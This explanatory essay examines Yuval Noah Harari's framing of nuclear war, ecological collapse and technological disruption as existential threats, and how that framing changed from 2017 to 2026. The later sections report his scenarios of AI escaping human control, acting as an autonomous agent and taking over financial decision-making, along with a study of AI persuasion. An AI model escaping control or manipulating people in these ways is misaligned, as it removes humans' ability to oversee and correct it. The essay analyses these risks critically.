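# Yuval Noah Harari on nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption as three existential challenges

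## What Harari said in 2018 and at Davos in 2020

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian, born in 1976, who took his doctorate at Oxford and has lectured at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He made his name with *Sapiens*, a history of humankind, and his books have sold more than 50 million copies, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Yuval Noah Harari*. Since 2017 he has argued that nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption are the three dangers humanity should concentrate on, and that no nation can deal with any of them alone. By technological disruption he means the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) and bioengineering could together do to work, freedom, equality and human biology. He made this case in his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (Harari, 2018) and again on 23 January 2020 in a speech at the World Economic Forum's annual winter meeting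 of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland.

Harari calls the three challenges existential, but he uses the word more loosely than risk researchers do, and the difference matters most for technological disruption. In risk research, an existential threat is a danger of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some researchers also count a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever end. A catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

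### The list before Davos

*21 Lessons* discusses the three challenges in its seventh chapter, "Nationalism", subtitled "Global problems need global answers". Harari had made the chapter's argument a year earlier in a magazine essay, *The age of disorder* (Harari, 2017), which asked what nationalists proposed to do about nuclear war, climate change and technological disruption. He argued that people extend their loyalty beyond the clan when a problem is too big for the clan. His example was villagers along the Yellow River, who came to feel Chinese because only a large state could control the river. He argued that a common enemy has the same effect, and that the three challenges were now common enemies of all humankind.

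So Harari first used the list to argue for a wider loyalty. That probably explains some of its contents, since he needed dangers that crossed borders, whether or not they could cause extinction.

Harari used several names for the three challenges. In an interview about the book with Worrall (2018), *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?*, he called them "our three biggest problems". In The Irish Times' interview *Yuval Noah Harari*, he called them "three main challenges". His essay of the same year, *We need a post-liberal order now*, calls them common problems, enemies and a "triple crisis". By May 2019 he was speaking of "three existential threats", as Euronews (2019) reported. His wording for the ecological challenge varied too. He usually said "climate change" in these years, though in 2017 he had already listed ocean acidification and ecological degradation alongside global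 warming. For Davos he chose "ecological collapse", which also covers the loss of species and ecosystems.

Harari also wrote in 2018 that voters should ask candidates what they will do about nuclear war, climate change and disruptive technologies, and how they picture the world of 2040. He advised against voting for those who can only talk about the past. *Yuval Noah Harari talks of the future of war, climate and AI* (Narayanan, 2018) reports that he gave an audience in Mumbai much the same advice that December, but with 2050 as the date.

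Harari never gave the three challenges equal space. Technology fills the whole first part of *21 Lessons*, with chapters on work, liberty and equality, while war has one chapter and ecology has none of its own.

### The Davos speech

The speech had the same imbalance. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, first named the three challenges, then said that nuclear war and ecological collapse were already familiar, so he would spend his time on technological disruption. He never explained how nuclear war or ecological collapse would endanger the species.

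Harari first warned that automation would soon eliminate "millions upon millions of jobs", and that although new jobs would appear, people might not learn the skills for them fast enough. His example was a fifty-year-old truck driver who loses his job to a self-driving vehicle and would have to become a software engineer or a yoga teacher. Workers would have to make such changes repeatedly. AI was nowhere near its full potential, so Harari expected a cascade of ever bigger disruptions in which each new job would itself soon change or vanish. Those who could not keep up would form a "useless class", by which he meant useless to the economic and political system, not to their friends and family. He thought their position worse than that of exploited workers, presumably because employers still need the workers they exploit, who can therefore bargain or strike.

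Harari then moved from inequality between classes to inequality between countries. In the nineteenth century the few countries that industrialised first, such as Britain and Japan, conquered and exploited most of the others. He said AI could repeat the pattern, with the United States and China far ahead. He described two ways a country might lose its independence. The first is economic. If it becomes cheaper to make textiles or cars in California than in Mexico, countries that depend on cheap labour lose their place in world trade. The second is political. If somebody in San Francisco or Beijing holds the full medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in a country, including their affairs and corrupt dealings, that outsider can control the country without sending soldiers. Harari called such a country a "data colony".

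Then came digital dictatorship, for which he offered what he called perhaps the defining equation of life in this century:

B x C x D = AHH!

B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power and D for data. Their product is the ability to "hack" humans, by which Harari meant understanding people better than they understand themselves. Whoever has that ability can predict people's feelings and decisions, then manipulate them, and eventually decide for them. The factors can't be given numbers, but multiplying them implies that the ability stays small while any one of them is close to zero. This fits Harari's explanation that the Gestapo and the KGB couldn't hack people because they understood too little biology and had too little computing power and data. He asked his listeners to imagine North Korea in twenty years, with everyone wearing a biometric bracelet. A citizen could clap and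 smile at the leader's speech, and the bracelet would still register their anger. He reminded the powerful people in the hall that Stalin's state had watched the party elite more closely than anyone else.

In the 2018 interview with Worrall, Harari had explained why such a regime might succeed when the dictatorships of the last century mostly lost. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both at one centre, which could not handle the load with twentieth-century technology. On this view, the Soviet Union lost the Cold War partly because its planners made worse decisions than a distributed system did, and a state with good enough machine-learning algorithms might not have the same trouble in 2030.

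Harari continued that even in a country that escapes dictatorship, authority could pass to algorithms. People already rely on Facebook's algorithm for news and Netflix's for what to watch. Similar systems might later choose their jobs and spouses, decide on their loans and set the central bank's interest rate. He worried that voters and ministers would then live under decisions that no human could explain to them. He guessed that perhaps one per cent of people understand the financial system now, and that in a couple of decades the number would be "exactly zero". He added that philosophers have no model of a life in which people no longer make the important decisions, so politicians hold powers that nobody has thought through.

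The last danger Harari described was biological and came from the power AI and biotechnology would give humans to redesign living things and create inorganic ones, after four billion years in which natural selection had shaped all life. He expected governments, companies and armies to enhance the qualities they need, such as intelligence and discipline, and to neglect compassion, artistic sensitivity and spirituality. He said these were possibilities, not prophecies. People had used the same industrial technology to build fascist, communist and liberal societies, and they would have a similar choice with AI. He then turned to global cooperation, using the football World Cup as his model of rival nations following common rules.

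### Which of these dangers is existential?

While discussing data colonies at Davos, Harari said he was not talking about "a science fiction scenario of robots rebelling against humans", and that much more primitive AI would be enough to upset the global balance. This may have been sensible for an audience of ministers and executives in early 2020, but it set aside the scenario many researchers have in mind when they call AI an existential threat, in which humans lose control of systems more capable than themselves.

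Harari had gone further in his 2017 essay, where he considered AI that surpasses human intelligence and takes charge of weapon systems, "with potentially calamitous consequences", and bioengineering that unleashes deadly new epidemics. Either might meet the strict definition. He raised neither in the Davos speech, where he mentioned killer robots and engineered babies only as examples of what an arms race would produce.

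A useless class and data colonies would both be great injustices, but neither amounts to extinction or permanent collapse. Harari compares data colonies to the empires that the industrial powers built in the nineteenth century. Those empires have fallen, which suggests that data colonies might not be permanent either.

Digital dictatorship comes closer to being an existential threat. A single surveillance state, however horrible, would leave the rest of humanity free to carry on, so even on the broader definition the regime would have to cover the world and be impossible to remove. Harari gave some reason to fear that it could not be removed, since a government that can read anger from a bracelet can stop a conspiracy early. He gave no reason to expect one regime to rule everywhere. The transfer of authority to algorithms is harder to classify. It need not kill anyone, and whether people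 could take the authority back would depend on how much they still understood, but Harari expected them to lose that understanding.

Whether re-engineering life is an existential threat depends on what one wants to preserve. If altered humans or inorganic beings replaced present-day people, *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, though some people would see the new beings as its descendants and would not call this extinction.

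Harari's plainest statement about extinction in the speech presents war as the cause and technology as something that makes war deadlier. Humans lived for thousands of years in what he called a jungle, where any two neighbouring countries might fight next year. If they return to that jungle with the technologies of this century, he said, "our species will probably annihilate itself".

Harari had already drawn this distinction in 2017, when he wrote that nuclear war and climate change threaten "only the physical survival of humankind", whereas disruptive technologies might change the very nature of humanity. He uses "existential" for both, though the second sense is closer to a question about what a human being is. In the introduction to *21 Lessons* he is more modest, saying that in this book the eventual creation of inorganic life interests him less than the threat to the welfare state and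 to institutions such as the European Union. The technological disruption that most of the book discusses is a serious political problem, but it is hard to see how it would end the species.

### Lost work and manipulation in late 2026

Two of the forecasts are specific enough to check. On work, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the group RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth before the pandemic implied. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly stopped hiring rather than dismissing staff. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings at entry level was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026,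 while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. The researchers warn that AI may not account for the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic.

If AI is the main cause, Harari was right about the direction but chose the wrong example, because the missing jobs are in offices and truck drivers belong to the part of the economy that grew. His word "irrelevance" is more accurate, since it describes young people nobody hires better than "unemployment" in the old sense does. But 1.5 million missing jobs in a country with about 32 million jobs of this kind are far too few to amount to a useless class.

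His doubts about retraining also look reasonable. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey study (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to move to new ones over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Transport is among the declining fields, so truck drivers may yet have to change occupations. The study also suggests that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, a possibility Harari had allowed for.

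The other forecast is manipulation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades people in four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for a children's charity as professional canvassers did.

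This resembles Harari's hacking of humans but works by a different mechanism. The AI systems won on volume, writing 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell to zero. In terms of the equation, the AI's advantage came from computing power, and it needed no bracelet or knowledge of anyone's biology to produce its arguments.

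A typical conversation in the main experiment lasted 14 minutes. None of the four experiments tested a state that monitors people's bodies around the clock, the case Harari described.

### How others misreported the speech

A journal later reprinted the speech as Harari's *How to survive the 21st century*, with the subtitle "Three existential threats to humanity". The abstract lists the three as social and economic upheaval, inequality due to AI, and the rise of digital dictatorships. All of these are parts of technological disruption, and the abstract omits nuclear war and ecological collapse. The error probably comes from the structure of the speech. Harari covered those two threats in a sentence, then said "First" before the upheavals in work, went on to inequality, and introduced digital dictatorship as "the other major danger", so a hurried reader could mistake these topics for the three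 threats. Quartz's newsletter from the event, *Climate strike, going home, and news from elsewhere* (2020), listed the three correctly.

The World Economic Forum itself made a smaller change in the caption to its video of the speech, *How to survive the 21st century with Yuval Noah Harari* (2020). Harari spoke of challenges to "our species", while the caption mentions a threat to "human civilization". A civilisation can fall without the species dying out, so the caption makes a weaker claim, and arguably better describes what he went on to discuss.

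People online have used Harari's vocabulary to make him look like the planner of the things he warns about. The clips and quotations that fact-checkers have examined share the themes of the 2020 speech but come from other occasions. In one video, a comedian edited Harari's 2018 Davos speech so that he seemed to recommend "organism hacking". The fact-checkers at Logically Facts reviewed the full speech in *False* (2022) and found that he was warning against digital dictatorships. Another clip shows him proposing drugs and computer games for "useless people". In *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic Forum'*, Malashenko (2023) traced it to a March 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which Harari said he had no solution and called the remark "just a wild guess". Harari has spoken at the World Economic Forum, but PolitiFact found that he holds no leadership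 position there.

Some viral posts mislead by cutting Harari's words short. One image quoted him as saying that "we just don't need the vast majority of the population". The Journal found that he did say this while describing economies that run on advanced technology, but that a few minutes later he called the prospect dystopian and suggested paying people to raise children and build communities. In a clip from April 2020, he describes governments that want to know what is happening under people's skin. The editor cut the end of his answer, which Lead Stories (2022) restored. In it, Harari said that such monitoring was necessary in the epidemic but could lead to new totalitarian regimes if it stayed in place.

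## How Sapienship and Harari changed the list

Harari founded Sapienship in 2019 with his husband and original agent, Itzik Yahav, according to a biography of him by the conference organiser Yalta European Strategy. The two men took the three challenges as their agenda. An early biography on the World Economic Forum's website says Sapienship clarifies the public conversation, supports the search for solutions and draws attention to the world's most important challenges, which it lists as "technological disruption, ecological collapse and the nuclear threat". This biography is undated but probably comes from Sapienship's first years, because it puts Harari's sales at 20 million copies, and the usual figure by 2024 was 45 million.

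By the summer of 2022, "global war" had replaced the nuclear threat on Sapienship's list. *Sapienship Herausforderungen* (Landl, 2022), posted on an Austrian peace website on 14 August, gives a German version of the list, with technological disruption first, ecological collapse second and global war third. Russia's invasion of Ukraine six months earlier is an obvious possible reason for the change, though Sapienship may have made it before the invasion.

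The new item, global war, is much broader than nuclear war. It includes a world war fought entirely with conventional weapons, which would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. Listing global war as an existential threat therefore requires an argument that listing nuclear war did not, and Harari gave one in 2024.

Sapienship later dropped the list from its description of its purpose. In *Sapienship*, a blog post from 2024 or later, Isherwood still found the three items under the heading "Challenges We Focus On". But the biography at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Harari is a research fellow, mentions only "the most important global challenges", without naming them. The World Economic Forum's current profile gives Sapienship's main goal as "to tell and retell our shared human story". A copy of Sapienship's homepage, *Focus on our shared humanity*, likewise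 describes the mission as telling the story that all people share, to promote trust and cooperation, though it still refers to global challenges.

Harari's own reasoning can explain the change. He told an audience in Tokyo in 2025 that distrust between humans was a bigger crisis than AI, and if people must trust one another before they can agree on rules, it makes sense to begin with trust. The new list may also simply fit Sapienship's work better. Sapienship now describes itself as a "content, research and production company", and much of what it produces is children's books and graphic versions of *Sapiens*. Isherwood also mentions donations to Ukraine and the World Health Organization, and investments in cultured meat and lab-grown milk. Most of this is better described as storytelling than as preventing nuclear war. However, the change will make it harder for outsiders to judge whether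 Sapienship is succeeding, since almost any popular history book could be said to promote trust.

### The 2 per cent estimate

While the list was still its agenda, Sapienship produced one unusually concrete piece of work, on the cost of preventing climate catastrophe. Harari presented it in a January 2022 essay in Time magazine, *The Surprisingly Low Price Tag on Preventing Climate Disaster*. He argued that humanity could avoid the worst by investing about 2 per cent of world GDP a year on top of what it already spent, or roughly $1.7 trillion of the then world GDP of around $85 trillion.

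Harari and his staff compared the results of existing reports rather than building an economic model. One of their main sources was the International Energy Agency's 2021 plan for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, in which annual energy investment rises from about 2.5 per cent of world GDP to about 4.5 per cent in 2030, then falls back. Harari found the same gap of about two percentage points in the 2018 report of the UN's climate panel. By his reading, clean-energy investment was about 1 per cent of GDP and had to reach about 3 per cent.

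The estimate mostly covers energy and transport. Harari acknowledged that farming, forestry and other land uses also cause emissions, but he thought people could cut many of these cheaply, for example by eating less meat and dairy. The figure does not include the cost of adapting to the warming that happens anyway. The agency's plan offers only about an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees, so it is an overstatement to say the money would prevent catastrophe.

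Some estimates are considerably higher. *The Net-Zero Transition*, published by the consultancy McKinsey in the same month, put the extra spending at $3.5 trillion a year, or about 4 per cent of world GDP at the time. Part of the difference is that McKinsey counted spending on land as well as energy. It also found that poorer countries and fossil fuel producers would have to spend a larger share of their income than others. A world average doesn't show this, and it matters a good deal for Harari's argument because countries that agree on the total can still disagree about who pays.

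Harari's main point still holds at 4 per cent. He wanted to persuade people who had gone from denying climate change to despairing about it that governments already move sums of this size from one purpose to another.

### Why global war became the key

In February 2024, Harari gave a lecture at Cambridge, *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order*, to mark the start of his fellowship. He named ecological collapse, technological disruption and global war as threats to "the very survival of the human species", then spent most of the lecture on war because he considered it the key to the other two.

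Harari thought a united humanity had the resources and wisdom to deal with the ecological crisis and with AI. A third world war could destroy civilisation directly, given the weapons that now exist. Otherwise it would do so indirectly, because governments would concentrate on fighting one another and neglect everything else. Harari asked whether humanity could prevent ecological collapse or an AI catastrophe during such a war, and answered "No, absolutely not". Governments would lack the necessary money and cooperation.

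Harari added that a third world war might already have begun. People in New York or Hiroshima in early 1941 knew of wars in Europe and East Asia, but did not know they were living through a single world war. Historians might one day date the start of the third to 24 February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. To stop the war spreading, he wanted Europe and the United States to commit so firmly to Ukraine that Russia would give up hope of a military victory and negotiate. He pointed out that their combined GDP was more than twenty times Russia's, and that they could give Ukraine $300 billion in frozen Russian assets without spending their own money.

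This argument changes how the three challenges relate. At Davos, Harari presented them as parallel problems that all required cooperation, but at Cambridge he treated war as deciding whether humanity can solve the other two. That makes "global war" a more sensible item than "nuclear war", since a conventional war between the great powers would also wreck cooperation. Harari even credits nuclear weapons with having prevented a third world war so far. But it also means that a conventional war is existential only indirectly, because it would distract people from ecological collapse and AI. If neither of those would end the species, such a war would not end it either.

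The claim about money is the weaker half of the argument, at least by Harari's own figures. If stopping climate change costs 2 per cent of GDP, even a country at war might find the sum. Cooperation is harder to replace, because rivals at war would have little reason to limit their use of fossil fuels or AI if they thought the limits made them more likely to lose.

Matthew Connelly, the historian who directed the Cambridge centre, questioned the argument on different grounds. He agreed that a global conflict would make the other problems harder in many ways, and that war is terrible for the environment. But he asked the audience to imagine a conflict between the United States and China. He had just heard an estimate that a blockade of Taiwan alone could cost the world some 10 per cent of its GDP, a worse shock than COVID-19. The last real progress on climate change, he recalled, came during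 the pandemic, when the economy slowed. A war might therefore reduce emissions, at least initially, while accelerating the development of military AI. He said the threats affect one another, but one doesn't always make the others worse.

Harari largely conceded this. He replied that existential threats constantly interact and may amplify one another or "perhaps sometimes run counter to each other", and said this was a good reason to have a centre that studied them together. He then returned to an earlier question about the stories people tell about history, without saying whether he still held to his "absolutely not".

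Connelly's example weakens the climate half of Harari's claim less than it first seems to. Global carbon dioxide emissions fell by roughly 5 per cent in 2020 and had nearly recovered a year later. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere, so a brief fall hardly affects it. A war that left countries poorer and more hostile could also easily delay permanent cuts. The effect on AI is less certain than either man suggested. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a blockade would cut AI developers off from them just as armies were asking for more. Connelly is right that the direction of each effect has to be worked out case by case, but that does little to weaken Harari's worry about cooperation.

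### How AI moved to first place

At Davos in 2020, Harari put aside the idea of machines rebelling against humans. He later said at Cambridge that within a few years AI could escape human control and "either enslave or annihilate us". The change came mainly in 2023, after ChatGPT made language models famous.

In *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, an essay for The Economist in April 2023, Harari wrote that people had long feared machines that would kill, enslave or replace them by physical means. He thought the new AI systems threatened civilisation from an unexpected direction, because they could manipulate and generate language. Laws, religions and money all consist of stories that people tell each other, so in his view anything that masters language gains access to all of them. By September he was calling AI an alien threat that could wipe out humanity.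 Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, quotes him as saying that this threat was coming from California instead of outer space.

The comparison with aliens also suited Harari's original purpose for the list, which was to give humanity a common enemy. At Cambridge the journalist Gillian Tett asked whether anything short of a Martian invasion could make people cooperate. Harari answered that the existential threats were the Martians, and that AI was the clearest case. If countries let AI escape their control, he said, the AI would win, rather than the Russians, the Americans or the Chinese. Connelly liked the image but objected that some humans seem to be welcoming the invaders. This is a serious difficulty for the whole strategy, because a common enemy unites people only if they agree that it is an enemy, and they may not agree about AI when it also cures diseases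 and makes fortunes.

Harari explained the new order of priorities most fully at Keio University in Tokyo on 16 March 2025. The university's president, Kohei Ito, asked why *Nexus*, Harari's 2024 book on the history of information networks, focused on AI when *21 Lessons* had described three threats. Harari gave three reasons, according to Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025).

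The first was speed. Harari said biotechnology could also transform the world, but AI was advancing "millions of times faster". He admitted that when he wrote *Homo Deus*, published in 2015, he had thought AI might take hundreds of years to surpass humans. Now people at American and Chinese companies were telling him they could have artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, within five years or even one. This is a good reason to deal with AI soon, since there may be less time to prevent harm from it than from the other threats, but it doesn't show that AI could do more harm.

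Harari also argued that AI's benefits make its dangers hard to see. AI could invent new medicines as well as new weapons, whereas nobody expects a nuclear war to do any good. That explains why a writer might spend more time on AI's dangers. But it is not a reason to rank AI ahead of ecological collapse, because fossil fuels also have enormous benefits, which are a large part of why climate change is so difficult to stop.

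His remaining reason was that AI is an agent and not a tool. He explained this most clearly in an interview with El País (July 2026), where he said that a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or murder someone, and nuclear energy cannot decide whether to light a city or destroy it. An AI weapon on a drone, he said, could decide which building to hit and could also invent a weapon that nobody had thought of. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about *Nexus*, Gardels reports his view that AI is "not a tool, but an alien agent".

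This is the strongest reason for calling AI an "existential threat" rather than a "serious political problem". If AI were only a tool, the dangers would be those Harari described at Davos, in which some people use it to exploit or control others. But if it pursues its own goals, everyone could lose control, including the people who built it. For that to happen, AI would also have to become so capable, and so deeply involved in running things, that people could no longer overrule it. Making decisions is not enough, since a chess program chooses its own moves and anyone can switch it off.

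In his question, Ito mistakenly listed the three threats in *21 Lessons* as nuclear war, biotechnology, and information technology together with AI, which splits technological disruption in two and leaves out ecological collapse. Harari does not correct him in the published record of the event. He compares AI with biotechnology and nuclear war, as Ito had invited him to, and so never explains why AI should come before ecological collapse.

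### Harari's position in 2026

Harari returned to Davos in January 2026, this time for a session on AI. World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) describes its theme as the balance between technological innovation and humanity. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* reports that Harari pressed world leaders to decide whether the law should recognise AIs as persons. He called the raising of children by AI "the biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history". Tracey, who spoke with him, was more hopeful and suggested that people might keep valuing human achievement for its own sake, as they admire Olympic athletes even though machines are faster.

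In July the El País interviewer, who had come to Lisbon from a heatwave in Madrid, began by asking why humans were destroying their own home. Harari answered that humans are the most intelligent animals and also the most delusional, then talked about power and happiness, and the conversation soon turned to AI. In August *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), in the Slovenian weekly Mladina, introduced another Lisbon interview with his view that people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. He sees the two dangers as closely connected, since the companies are racing to build the systems that might escape control.

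His most discussed forecast of the year comes from a filmed interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, which the magazine released in late August. She had recently interviewed Elon Musk, who predicted that within ten years AI would far surpass human intelligence and that people would probably not keep control of it. InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026) reports that Harari thought both outcomes quite likely on present trends, but not inevitable. He objected that calling them inevitable relieves the heads of AI companies of responsibility. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he also said humanity might already have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028.

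Harari's main example of a takeover in that interview was finance. According to the Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he expects people to hand financial decisions to AI voluntarily, because it easily handles mathematics that human brains find hard. The AI would then devise instruments far more complicated than bonds and shares. In a crash, a president might have to follow instructions from the AI that no adviser could explain, much as cows know nothing of the cheques and shares that govern their lives. This scenario involves no machine rebellion. He described the same transfer of authority in 2020, but he now expects it in about ten years rather than a couple of decades. He also now concludes that AI, rather than a human elite, would then be in charge. It remains unclear how this would lead to annihilation.

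The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) is an edited extract from Harari's event with the journalist Maria Ressa in London on 5 October. Ressa asked whether AI developers should stop or pause, and he said no, because AI can do a lot of good in medicine and transport. His advice was "don't race to superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every intellectual task. He called that race "ideological, almost religious", and thought companies could concentrate on putting existing systems to good use.

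He argued against the race on the grounds that history and evolution offer no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Chickens do not control humans, he said, and the gap between humans and AI would probably be at least as wide. The comparison is incomplete, because chickens did not design humans and had no chance to choose their goals or test them first. The danger depends on whether AI's designers can use those opportunities reliably, and examples from evolution can't settle that.

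The advice is also hard to follow because companies use the same general-purpose models for medicine, programming and research into better AI. An improvement made for a hospital may therefore also bring superintelligence closer. Harari did not say how to distinguish useful development from the race to superintelligence.

In the headline of The Nerve's article, Harari is quoted saying that fascism "isn't the worst-case scenario", because "fascism is still human". The digital dictatorship he described in 2020 still had a human at the top.

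## Whether nations can meet these threats on their own

A government that took Harari's advice and stayed out of the race to superintelligence would still have to worry about governments that joined it. His case against acting alone differs by threat and is stronger for some than others.

### Harari's argument for each threat

Harari argued in 2017 that humanity survived the Cold War because the great powers changed how they dealt with each other and built an international system that restrained them. A nation that abandons this system cannot protect even itself, because its own weapons will not stop somebody else's missiles. In his 2018 essay, Harari wrote that agreements signed by foreign leaders saved him from being obliterated in a nuclear war at the age of eleven. He was probably referring to the treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range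 missiles, since they signed it in 1987, the year he turned eleven.

Harari argues that a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. In 2017 he thought serious measures would slow economic growth, so an American administration that took them alone would lose the next election and a Chinese one would risk a revolution. He also thought that if 200 governments followed 200 different strategies, none was likely to succeed. He considered nationalism even more dangerous on climate change than on nuclear weapons, because even the most ardent nationalist can see the danger of a bomb, whereas warming is slow enough for people to put off or leave to others.

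The premise about growth now looks much weaker. Harari later put the extra cost at only about 2 per cent of world GDP, and solar panels and batteries have become so cheap that many countries now want them even apart from their climate benefits.

His main example for technology is a ban on human genetic engineering. He told Worrall that the United States could forbid it, but if the Chinese were engineering "super-humans", Americans would soon be tempted to break their own ban to avoid falling behind. In the 2017 version the rival was North Korea, a stronger example because it shows that even a poor and isolated country could undo a superpower's decision. He applies the same reasoning to killer robots, arguing that each government tries to build them first because it believes that it is good and its rivals are unscrupulous.

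Harari gave a newer example at Davos in 2026. Some countries may recognise AIs as legal persons while others refuse, and Digital Watch reports that he expected this to cause international tension. He compared the arrival of millions of AIs to an immigration crisis in which the newcomers might be loyal to a foreign company or government. A country that refused to recognise AIs would presumably still have to decide whether to trade with foreign companies they owned or ran.

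Harari concluded in his 2020 speech that "good nationalists must be also globalists". He defines nationalism as loving one's compatriots rather than hating foreigners, and argues that protecting compatriots now requires cooperation with foreigners. He defines globalism as a commitment to some global rules, without a world government or unlimited immigration. His model was the football World Cup, where the French and the Croatians support their own teams fiercely but can't play each other unless they agree on the rules.

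The football comparison makes global rules look easier than they are. A team gains nothing by rejecting the offside rule, because it doesn't get a game, and a referee punishes cheating on the spot. But a country that stays out of a climate agreement still enjoys the milder climate that others have paid for. Harari did say that agreement would be much more difficult than in football. He also wants things that go well beyond rules of play, such as a global safety net for workers in poorer countries who lose their jobs to automation. Somebody would have to pay for that, so it would resemble taxation.

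### The arms race as two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps test Harari's claims about arms races, though he doesn't use it himself. Suppose two countries can each hold back from a dangerous technology or race to develop it. The scores here are invented, and higher is better.

| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | A race nobody gains by winning |
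|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, each chooses whether to race or hold back. If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 points by racing and 1 by holding back. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust does not help, because even a country certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing.

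A penalty of more than one point for racing would solve the problem, and the prospect of many more rounds might too. Suppose each country shows restraint until the other betrays it, then races in every later round. The betrayer gains one point once and then loses one point in each later round, so restraint is worthwhile if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. This offers some hope for limiting nuclear arsenals, which countries build over decades, but less for superintelligence, where there might be only one round.

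But Harari says that it doesn't matter who wins an AI arms race, because "the loser will be humanity". If that is right, racing alone must be worse than mutual restraint even for the winner, as in the right-hand column. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. The expected scores are then:

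Restrain: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

Race: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

The two are equal when *p* is 0.5, and above that restraint is the better choice. Two countries with the same interests could therefore end up with 4 each or 2 each, depending only on what they expect of each other.

This fits Harari's claim at Keio University that distrust between humans is what makes AI so dangerous. He said AI developers tell him they would like to slow down, but that if they did, competitors they can't trust would win and the most ruthless would rule the world. According to Keio University X Dignity Center, when he asks whether they can trust the superintelligent AI they are building, they say yes. Ten days later, he called this combination "extremely scary" in a discussion that Peking University's *Boom or doom* (2025) summarises.

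Developers' trust in their own AI matters more than Harari allows. Those who have it expect to gain by winning the race, so they believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would keep racing even if they trusted their competitors more. Harari would have to convince them both that their rivals are reliable and that the AI they are racing to build is dangerous.

Harari's slogan also can't be literally true if his example of the broken ban is right. If the winner and loser of a race ended up equally badly off, no country would fear being left behind, and the United States would have no reason to abandon its ban. Losing must be worse than winning, and the worse it is, the more a country has to trust its rival before it holds back. If the country left behind scored −2 instead of 1, restraint would be the better choice only when the rival was at least 80 per cent likely to restrain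 itself too. His warnings about bankrupt countries and data colonies may therefore encourage people who believe them to race.

In 2018 he wrote that greater trust is "the only thing" that can prevent such races. He thought the French would probably believe the Germans if they promised that they had no secret laboratory for killer robots under the Bavarian Alps, and he wanted Americans and Chinese to trust each other as much. Inspection can partly replace trust, however, because a country that can count its rival's missiles does not have to take its rival's word for the number. AI is harder to inspect than missiles, though the largest data centres are difficult to hide.

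### The case for the nation

The Japan Times (2018) published a reply to Harari complaining that his analysis was biased towards global concerns. His verdict on nationalism might have been very different if he had started from inequality, political instability, social divisions and weak government. This is a fair objection to judging nationalism in general by the three challenges, but it doesn't show that a nation can handle them alone.

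The Israeli philosopher Yoram Hazony made a more ambitious case for an order of independent nation-states in *The Virtue of Nationalism*, which came out within weeks of *21 Lessons*. Routkevitch, who interviewed him, noted that people regularly present him as an influence on Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Viktor Orbán. In a critical Quillette review, also titled *The Virtue of Nationalism* (2018), an internationalist still found this argument the most impressive part of the book.

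In *The Liberty of Nations*, an essay adapted from his book, Hazony (2018) argues that people obey laws, pay taxes and serve in the army even when the party they oppose is in power because they feel a loyalty that comes from a shared heritage and a history of facing adversity together. He credits this loyalty for the growth of free institutions in national states such as England and the Netherlands, and says only coercion held the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia together. He also argues that independent nations compete as businesses do, each trying its own way of living, and that this competition produces ideas no planner would have had.

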